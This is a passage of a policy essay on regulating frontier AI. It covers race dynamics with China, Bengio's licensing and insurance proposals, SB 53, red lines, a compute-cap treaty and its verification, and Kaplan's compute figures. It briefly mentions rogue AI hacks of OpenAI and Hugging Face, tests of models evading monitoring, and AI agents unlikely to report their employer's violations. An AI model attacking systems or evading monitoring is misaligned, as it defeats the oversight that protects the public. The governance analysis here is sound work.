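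A LessWrong reader, RogerDearnaley, gave a fairly simple answer to his charge of dishonesty in a comment under StanislavKrym's post. Suppose Amodei thinks there is about an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic leads at full speed, and only about 60% if someone else does. He would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely, so he could keep building while sincerely asking everyone to slow down. But the leaders of other companies may each believe the same about themselves, and they can't all be right.

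### China and the choice to race

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project calculates that a six-week delay sets back progress towards dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so China gains only about that much, not the eighth to a quarter of the lead that six weeks would suggest. Critics can reasonably object that such a measure is too weak or that it is too generous to China, but the two objections are hard to reconcile.

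The objection is much stronger against a slowdown long enough to matter. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than the whole lead he describes. He argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei backs three bills to do so. Tighter chip controls might provide the extra year if they doubled the lead. Otherwise, the democracies would have to let China catch up or persuade it to slow down too, and Amodei's third step would no longer be optional. Lifland thinks alignment needs many years, so he reaches that conclusion whatever the lead's exact size.

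Bengio argues that the race to build more capable AI is not inevitable, because it results from choices that companies and governments could make differently. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* quotes the 2023 letter he signed, which described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race".

RogerDearnaley's numbers show how this can be true even though each company feels trapped. A company that stops by itself lowers the chance of things going well from 80% to 60%, so it keeps going. If we also assume that everyone slowing down together would raise the chance to 90%, then all the companies should prefer that by their own reasoning. Nothing about the technology forces them to race. But no single company can make the choice for the others, and each would want proof that its competitors had slowed down before it gave up its lead. Evaluators might supply that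 proof for companies in San Francisco, but American and Chinese companies would need their governments to arrange it.

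## Licences, liability and international agreements

If American and Chinese companies are to slow down together, their governments have to set the limit and check that everyone keeps to it. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, Bengio called on governments to agree that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. He proposed four legal measures:

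- *Proof of safety*: developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and later that it is safe to deploy.
- *Licences*: frontier AI needs a licence, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do.
- *Insurance*: developers have to carry liability insurance.
- *Incident reports*: developers report every security incident, using a shared definition of what counts as one.

### Proof of safety before training

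At present, a company that is unsure whether its next model will be safe can usually train it anyway. Bengio would make the company wait until it had persuaded independent experts that the model would be safe. Safety research would then be the only way to get permission, so a company in a hurry would have a strong reason to fund the research.

Checking before training also covers the internal work that a release test misses, including the runs that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

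But before training there is no model to examine. A developer could show how well its sandboxes contain models, how smaller models trained by the same method behaved, and when it would pause training to run tests. This evidence is useful, but a larger model may do things the smaller ones could not. Bengio's speech does not specify how much evidence would be enough. On a strict reading, his rule would halt frontier training until someone found a better kind of proof.

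### Licences and insurance

A licence gives a regulator power over a developer for as long as the developer stays in business. The developer has to keep its monitoring and security in order or it could lose the licence, whereas it could relax after passing a single test.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of damage to other people, and that $50 million of extra safety work would cut the chance to 0.5%. The work prevents $75 million of expected damage, so it is worth doing. A company that doesn't have to pay for the damage saves $50 million by skipping the work. A company that is liable and could afford to pay the whole $5 billion does the work. But a start-up worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the work avoids only $15 million of its expected losses, and it skips the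 work too.

Compulsory insurance would correct this. An insurer covering the full $5 billion would need a premium of at least $100 million without the safety work and $25 million with it, so the start-up could save $75 million by spending $50 million. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company before anything goes wrong.

Insurers would struggle to price the largest losses. Nuclear power, one of Bengio's precedents, had this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per American reactor. Congress responded in 1957 by adding government cover and capping operators' liability. AI insurers would have even less experience to go on. They could probably price the theft of a customer database, but they could not insure against extinction at any premium, because no one would be left to make a claim.

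### California's missing incident

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has tried a milder version of these ideas. Its governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature dropped liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

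SB 53 then failed to cover the OpenAI hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Among other incidents, the law requires companies to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the July attacks injured nobody. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because these are far more common than crashes and often reveal the same faults. If an AI law requires reports only after someone is injured, regulators lose most of that information, which is a good argument for Bengio's broader reporting rule.

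*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. A company that has just paid for new safeguards has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for them too, so the request does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had come to support regulation in general.

### Aviation-style tests and red lines

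In his June 2026 policy essay, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He had previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly which tests would matter. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own voluntary rules, where unimportant requirements took up most of the effort while serious risks were left out.

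By June Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above some threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a public agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough. He would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

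A developer facing such a test would probably check for the four dangers early, since failing at the end would delay its sales. The power to block would apply only to releases, but Amodei's November principles, which require a risk assessment when training starts, partly meet Bengio's position.

Bengio and Amodei still differ about which countries should act together. Bengio wants an agreement among all countries, while Amodei would start with a coalition of democracies that share chips with one another, deny them to rivals and coordinate their safety rules. He hopes the benefits of membership will eventually attract every country. This plan gives China a reason to join, but also a reason to suspect that the safety rules are meant to keep it behind.

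Russell proposes red lines, specific things that no AI system may do. His examples include copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers and helping terrorists make biological weapons. Developers would have to show that their systems won't cross the lines, and if a system did cross one, regulators would take it off the market. Red lines are easier to apply than a general ban on harm because an inspector can usually establish whether a model broke into a computer.

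Red lines don't cover dangers that nobody thought to list. If developers can't show that a large language model will never cross them, the rule amounts to a ban on such models. Russell accepts this, and told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the difficulty of preventing violations was no excuse.

### How countries could check one another

A national licence does not bind laboratories abroad. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a treaty to limit computing worldwide, with elements from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the hardware itself reporting to the agency how much computing it had done.

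The most detailed plan for checking compliance is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has long been pessimistic about alignment. They did not create modern AI, but their draft describes how the prohibition that Hinton, Bengio and Russell called for in 2025 could work in practice.

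The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is strict, since Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

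Inspectors would combine several checks, because each one misses something:

- *Counting chips.* Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors can follow new ones from the factory. Existing chips are harder to find. Governments would look for them using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and surprise inspections.
- *Inspecting data centres.* A chip's location does not reveal its use. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.
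- *Reporting training runs.* Developers would declare medium-sized runs in advance and use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.
- *Protecting whistleblowers.* A better algorithm may take few chips to discover, so inspectors could miss it. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Inspectors would interview them, and those who reported violations would have protection.

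A lower limit on the size of a run leaves less room for error in the chip inventory. Suppose a country has bought 100,000 chips, inspectors can find only 92,000, and each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an H100. The missing 8,000 would need about five months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, but they could pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in a day and a half.

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse. They consider this better than a race to superintelligence. Countries would first punish violations with sanctions and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the offender's AI development by other means. The draft does not specify those means, and a state that expected them to include an air strike might hesitate to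 sign.

### Anthropic's figures and the problem with a fixed limit

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that make limits on computing power look less reliable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of the computing power used had typically been too high. Better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains, though Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

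SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes most of the year's Claude models. Legislators presumably did not expect this. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned nearly two years earlier that laws based on the scale of pretraining would become less effective as companies found other ways to improve their models.

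Moving the threshold to a lower number helps only for a while. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold every year. A more recent estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (2025), is about sixfold. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, continued progress at those rates would have this effect:

| Years from now | Operations needed, falling threefold a year | Operations needed, falling sixfold a year |
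|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²¹ |

At the faster rate, it would take less than three years before a developer could legally train an equally capable model under the 10²⁴ limit. The inspectors would soon have trouble too, because sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep in an unmonitored building, would need about 200 years for the run today but about eight weeks after four years of sixfold annual gains.

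Aguirre's agency could lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues note that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring those may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. They therefore want to restrict research as well as training. Kaplan's figures support restricting research, since a limit on computing power alone would not affect the main source of recent progress.

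Restricting research is harder, though, and becomes more so as AI does more of the work. Inspectors can interview 10,000 scientists, one of whom may report a violation, but a company's AI agents are less likely to report their employer. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned, however, that if AI could automate much of AI research, governments would need to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

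backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. In reply, another user, Vladimir_Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that Anthropic could now train an equivalent with about 10²⁶. If so, the most dangerous models still need a large data centre, and inspectors could still find it. They would have less time to set up the inspections than the draft's readers might have assumed.

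Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so a lower loss is better. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, but it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

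A limit on pretraining loss alone could therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the stage that Bengio blames for the summer's misbehaviour. Kaplan would instead combine tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. These tests measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they are easier to dispute, and a rival government can't check any of them by counting chips.

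Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a different use for computing records. Companies would log what all their chips were doing and publish audited totals, so that outsiders could see whether they were moving computing capacity away from making models more capable. In one illustration, the share used for making models more capable falls from 66% to 20%. Because the limit on this share applies to the whole research effort, a company couldn't avoid it by splitting a large training run into small ones. They admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

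### Jet engines in 1920

LeCun has compared regulating AI out of fear of superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet engines ran in 1937, and nobody in 1920 could have written sensible rules for them. The comparison is somewhat persuasive when applied to the Scher draft, which is meant to prevent a technology that does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues say the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a guess.

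The jet comparison works less well against licences and safety tests. Before jets existed, countries were already regulating the aircraft they had. An international convention signed in Paris in 1919 required planes on international flights to carry certificates of airworthiness. Amodei's tests for hacking likewise concern something that models can already do. A government that wrote its jet rules late could also still ground the jets, but people who fear losing control of AI doubt that they would get the same chance to stop it.

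Regulation could also entrench the largest companies, because they can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than start-ups can. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, warns that high compliance costs can worsen the concentration of power that Amodei fears. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, but start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden. A revenue test also exempts from those duties a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing.

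David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, makes this complaint in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The article quotes him describing a bill written by Anthropic that treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI. He thinks it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At the speed assumed above, a training run of that size takes about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. Many start-ups can afford that, so his complaint has some merit.

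On 30 November Sacks added that 10²⁵ is about one-hundredth of the computing power used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's post appeared four days later. If most of 2026's Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, they exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. Raising it to 10²⁶ would exempt the start-ups, but also most Claude models. No single threshold now separates the two groups, and a law could work better if it used computing power only to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties apply.

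### Written promises and spoken ones

Congress has passed none of this. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is much more drastic than the bill Sacks describes. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

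On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Brockman and the heads of Google and Meta. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised to maintain internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up board committees to review the findings. Some were already doing parts of this. According to the accord, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

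Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. A moral obligation affects only developers who mind breaking it, and the accord has no equivalent of a licence that a regulator can withdraw. Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to stifle AI's growth.

The United States and China have agreed on even less. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Afterwards Trump explained his reluctance to go further: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." He and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control".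 Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

An incident channel is still a reasonable place to begin. Scher and colleagues would reach their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control usually has. They expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips. An incident channel cannot settle that suspicion, and neither government has yet offered to let the other inspect its data centres.
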